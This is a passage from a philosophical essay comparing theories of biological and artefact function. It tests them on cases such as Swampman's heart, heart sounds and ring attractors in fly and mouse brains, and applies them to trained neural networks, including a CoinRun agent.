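Swampman's heart has a function immediately under Robert Cummins's causal-role theory, which requires only that a part contribute to some capacity of the system containing it. The heart's function relative to circulation is to pump.

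But investigators choose which capacity to explain. Someone who builds stethoscopes may want to know how a body produces sounds that a doctor can hear, and relative to that capacity, the heart's function is to thump. Boorse's leak has the function of releasing gas relative to the laboratory's capacity to knock people out. The Brains Blog objects that neurons produce heat as well as electrical signals, and that the theory counts both as functions. So the theory distinguishes effects relevant to a question from irrelevant ones, which is different from distinguishing functions from accidents. This isn't a problem if the question is how a system works, and ablation provides evidence about this kind of function.

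The philosophers Gualtiero Piccinini and Corey Maley, building on a paper by Piccinini and Garson, restrict which capacities count as functions. In *The Ontology of Functional Mechanisms*, Maley and Piccinini define functions as stable contributions to the objective goals of organisms. Piccinini lists these goals as survival, development, reproduction and helping others. The stability requirement excludes lucky coincidences. For example, someone with a headache goes out to buy painkillers, and a bomb destroys their office while they are out. The headache saved their life, but saving lives is not a function of headaches because they don't regularly do it.

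Elselijn Kingma found a problem with an early version of this *goal-contribution account*, which Piccinini describes in *Teleological Functions*. A full stomach may stop digesting because its owner is running hard or because poison has paralysed it. It contributes equally little in both cases, but only the poisoned stomach is malfunctioning. Piccinini answers that a body with limited resources has to trade some functions off against others. The runner's stomach is idle because the muscles need the blood, but no such trade-off explains why the poisoned stomach has stopped.

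For artefacts, the relevant goals are those of the users. The lucky network's French circuit can therefore have a function, but so can leftovers. If users often provide the input for which the made-up network's leftover weight of 0.7 happens to be right, that weight regularly contributes to their goals, so it has a function. A defender could accept this, but the account then can't distinguish what training kept for its effects from what training merely left alone.

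### Typical contributions

Rubner (2023), in *Mechanistic Explanations and Teleological Functions*, argues that Garson and Piccinini's version also fails to exclude the heart sounds that alert a doctor. On their definition, an effect is a function if two probabilities are more than negligible:

- the probability that the part contributes to survival or reproduction;
- the probability that it does so through this effect, given that it contributes at all.

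Hearts clearly meet the first condition. They also seem to meet the second for heart sounds, because doctors would be unlikely to listen to hearts if the sounds had only a negligible chance of helping.

Rubner instead requires the effect to be a *typical* way for parts of that type to contribute, which means that nearly all the parts that contribute do so in that way. If a doctor listens to four hearts and one is diseased, only that heart's sounds help to keep its owner alive. One in four is far from nearly all, so this is not a typical way for hearts to contribute. Sperm still have the function of fertilising eggs, although most of them never do, because those that contribute to reproduction nearly always do so by fertilising an egg.

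Rubner tests the definition on hearts and sperm, but noses seem to cause more trouble. Functions on this theory are relative to circumstances, so polar bear fur has the function of reducing heat loss in the Arctic but not in the tropics. When people wear glasses, nearly all their noses help them to see, and so to avoid accidents, by holding the glasses up. By Rubner's definition, holding up glasses therefore appears to be one of the nose's functions. Rubner could reply that it is a function only relative to wearing glasses, but theories of function were supposed to exclude this case.

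The theory has advantages, though. If a mutation gives a bacterium an enzyme that digests a new sugar, a selected-effects theorist has to say that the first such enzyme has no function. On Rubner's theory it has one immediately, because one out of one is "nearly all". Rubner would withdraw the claim if most later enzymes of that type failed to digest the sugar, so a theory meant to avoid depending on history can end up depending on the future. Similarly, Rubner thinks that a "swamp system" could have functions, since its parts would presumably do the same work in any offspring.

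Rubner also points to how scientists discover functions. In the early 1960s, researchers removed the thymus, an organ near the heart, from newborn rats and rabbits and observed how the animals developed. They inferred that the thymus produces lymphocytes, cells that the immune system needs. They offered no evolutionary evidence and apparently had none.

An etiological theorist can answer, as with Harvey, that people can recognise a function without knowing what makes it one. Rubner replies that this answer assumes, as Neander had argued, that malfunction would be impossible without a history of selection. On Rubner's theory, an organ can malfunction by being unable to do what organs of its type typically do. That seems enough to reject Neander's assumption, but not to show that the thymus researchers were using Rubner's notion of function.

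### Systems that maintain themselves

*Organisational theories*, which Matteo Mossio and colleagues developed, define a function as a part's contribution to maintaining a system that in turn maintains the part. The heart circulates nutrients that keep the body alive, and the body keeps the heart alive. Swampman's body works in the same way, so under these theories its heart has a function even though Swampman has no ancestors.

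Garson objects that organisational theories either give functions to far too many things or turn into versions of the selected-effects theory. When heart sounds alert a doctor who then helps to save the patient, they help to maintain the system that maintains the heart, so these theories would give them a function. Reproductive organs raise the second problem, because sperm do nothing to maintain the body that made them. An organisational theorist can extend the system to include later generations, but then a part's function depends on how earlier parts of that type helped to bring later ones into existence, as it does in the selected-effects theory.

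A finished network fits this approach poorly. Living things need a constant supply of energy and materials to keep their organisation, whereas a file of weights can sit unchanged on a disk for years. During training with weight decay, a circuit's effect on the loss helps keep the circuit in place, but once training ends, the circuit's activity no longer affects its weights.

The table shows what each theory seems to imply about three effects.

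| Theory | Swampman's heart pumps blood | Heart sounds alert a doctor | Noses hold up glasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected effects | Accident | Accident | Accident |
| Causal role | Function | Function, relative to diagnosis | Function, relative to wearing glasses |
| Goal contribution | Function | Disputed | Probably a function |
| Typical contribution | Function | Accident | Function, relative to wearing glasses |
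| Organisational | Function | Function for that patient | Function |

### An exchange over selection

In 2024, defenders of the goal-contribution account and the selected-effects theory debated these problems on The Brains Blog. In *Selection is Inescapable*, Hundertmark, Roloff and Bellazzi argued that the goal-contribution account goes wrong when a disease becomes common. Suppose pneumonia prevents most lungs from supplying the blood with oxygen. Lungs then no longer make this contribution regularly, so the account seems to imply that supplying oxygen is no longer their function and that the diseased lungs are not malfunctioning.

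Another question is how often an effect has to help to count as a function. Rita Marley's dreadlocks once slowed a bullet and may have saved her life, but stopping bullets isn't what hair is for. Heart sounds help doctors diagnose disease far more often than sperm fertilise eggs, yet only fertilisation is a function. A selected-effects theorist can say that an effect helps often enough if it actually caused selection to favour the trait.

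Dong and Piccinini, in *Rethinking Functions*, replied that functions are the contributions parts make *when they do contribute*. Even in a pandemic, any lung that helped its owner survive would do so by supplying oxygen. They suggested that an effect is regular enough to count as a function if natural selection *could* act on it. On their view, selection favours hearts that pump because pumping is already a function.

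Hundertmark replied by asking whether any part of the type actually has to produce the effect. If none has to, the womb has the function of releasing mature eggs, since selection would favor a womb that did so. If some wombs or lungs must produce the effect now, the pandemic problem returns.

The natural solution is to require only that some parts of that type produced the effect in the past. Hundertmark and colleagues had suggested looking to past contributions for a similar reason. This makes function depend on history again, but not necessarily on selection. Lungs could keep their function through a pandemic because earlier lungs supplied oxygen, even if no lungs had ever competed with worse ones. So the exchange gives a better argument for requiring history than for requiring selection.

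Dong and Piccinini also mention bacteria that acquire genes directly from other bacteria. A gene for antibiotic resistance helps the recipient at once, before selection has had time to act on the gene in the recipient's lineage. But as Hundertmark pointed out, the gene may have a long history of selection in other bacteria, so the case is more like copying a file than getting a useful gene by luck.

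Both sides came to accept more than one notion of function. Hundertmark and colleagues proposed "blueprint functions", the contributions a part would make if its whole system were fully functional and in its natural environment. Past selection determines what counts as fully functional and natural, but the part itself needn't have undergone selection. Capraru (2024) combines the two approaches differently in *Teleological functional explanations*, adding a secondary condition about goals to an etiological theory.

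### What history contributes to science

An etiological theory would be more than a choice of words if scientists needed history to interpret their results. In *How etiology does, and how it should, shape modeling choices in neuroscience*, Elber-Dorozko argues that researchers who compare trained networks with brains already rely on history.

In a well-known study, Yamins and colleagues trained a network to classify objects in pictures, without using any data about neurons. They found that its last layer could predict 48.5% of the variation in the responses of individual neurons in a high-level visual area of monkeys' brains, about twice as much as other models. They explained this etiologically, saying that evolution and development had selected the monkeys' visual system for high performance on recognition tasks like those used to train the network.

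Elber-Dorozko objects that brains didn't develop to recognize objects on unrelated backgrounds. The researchers had used such backgrounds so that the network couldn't use them as a clue, whereas animals see objects in their usual surroundings. To show why this matters, Elber-Dorozko imagines a scientist who has never seen a light bulb, notices that it gives off heat and builds a radiator to explain it. Both get hot when connected to electricity, but the radiator is a poor guide to how the bulb produces heat, because the bulb's function is to give light, and its thin wire in a glass tube makes sense only in view of that function. People's ability to play chess may be like the bulb's heat, since brains didn't evolve for chess. If so, a program designed only to play chess well probably won't explain how people do it.

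A correlation between a model and a brain doesn't settle the matter. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard methods of neuroscience to a microprocessor running video games. They found what looked like a "Donkey Kong transistor", although nobody had designed any transistor for a particular game. Comparisons between artificial networks can mislead too. Landau and Keren discuss work by Gröger and colleagues, who found that larger models have more opportunities to resemble one another by chance, and that many reported similarities disappeared when they controlled for this.

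In *What can be inferred from a ring in the fly brain?*, Elber-Dorozko makes the stronger claim that evidence about neurons supports explanations of what they do only if functions are historical. The argument starts from a theory of how animals keep track of which way their heads are facing. On this theory, a group of neurons acts as a *ring attractor*, a system whose stable states form a ring, with one state for each direction and neighbouring states for similar directions. The system stays in one state until something changes it.

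In fruit flies, the ring is a physical part of the brain, with a single patch of strong activity that moves round it as the fly turns. In mice, nobody has found a physical ring. Researchers recorded many neurons in the thalamus, a region deep in the brain, where these neurons are scattered among others in no apparent order. When the researchers simplified the neurons' combined activity mathematically, the possible patterns formed a ring, and the position on it closely matched the direction of the mouse's head.

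Most people find the evidence from flies more convincing than the evidence from mice. Elber-Dorozko argues that causal roles can't explain why, because both sets of neurons could play the same role. Nor can a causal role explain why neurons have the properties they do. Similarly, people use mercury in thermometers because it expands when heated, but that use doesn't explain why it expands. A history of selection for tracking direction, however, would explain why a fly has an anatomical ring with its directions in order, and it is hard to think of another explanation. In mice, the neurons might belong to a larger group that does something else, and match head direction only as a by-product.

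I find this persuasive about why the ring exists, but less so about whether causal-role theorists can explain the difference. An orderly ring also suggests how each neuron now connects to its neighbours and makes the idea easier to test, so someone with no interest in history would still have a reason to find the fly more convincing.

Artificial networks can't usually provide this kind of anatomical evidence. In an ordinary layer, swapping two neurons along with all their connections leaves the network's output unchanged, so training doesn't favor placing related neurons side by side. In the network that learned modular addition by turning numbers into rotations, the circle is a pattern of activity, as in the mouse, and not an arrangement of neurons. But researchers can retrain a network under different conditions, which they can't do with the evolution of flies.

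Elber-Dorozko accepts that two systems with different histories can perform a task in the same way. A system's history is therefore evidence about how it works, but not part of what makes it work that way.

### Which question each theory answers

The lucky network shows that history has no separate influence on behaviour. Given the same weights and input, a network does the same thing however it got those weights. Even the effects of further training depend only on its present state, including anything the training program has stored, and on what happens during that training.

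In practice, nobody can check every input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ sequences of just ten tokens. Knowing how a network was trained therefore helps researchers decide where to look for problems. Someone who knows that the coin was at the right-hand end of every CoinRun training level has a good reason to test the network with the coin somewhere else. But the result depends on the weights, and researchers who understood those completely could predict it without knowing about the training.

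This makes a form of pluralism reasonable, in which different theories answer different questions. Hundertmark rightly insists that pluralists say where each notion applies, since otherwise they could escape any counterexample by switching to another notion. For a circuit in a trained network, the division might look like this:

| Question | What answers it | Does the lucky duplicate get the same answer? |
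|---|---|---|
| Why does the circuit exist? | What it did during training, if training kept it for that | No |
| What counts as failure? | What training kept it for, or what its users need | Only if the standard is what users need |
| What will it do on new inputs? | Its causal role in the present network | Yes |

Of these questions, only whether something has failed requires choosing a standard. The CoinRun agent that runs past the coin fails by the standard of the people who wanted it to get the coin, but its tendency to run right needn't be malfunctioning. A duplicate of that agent that arose by chance would behave the same way and fail by the same standard, but the coins' past location wouldn't explain why it runs right.
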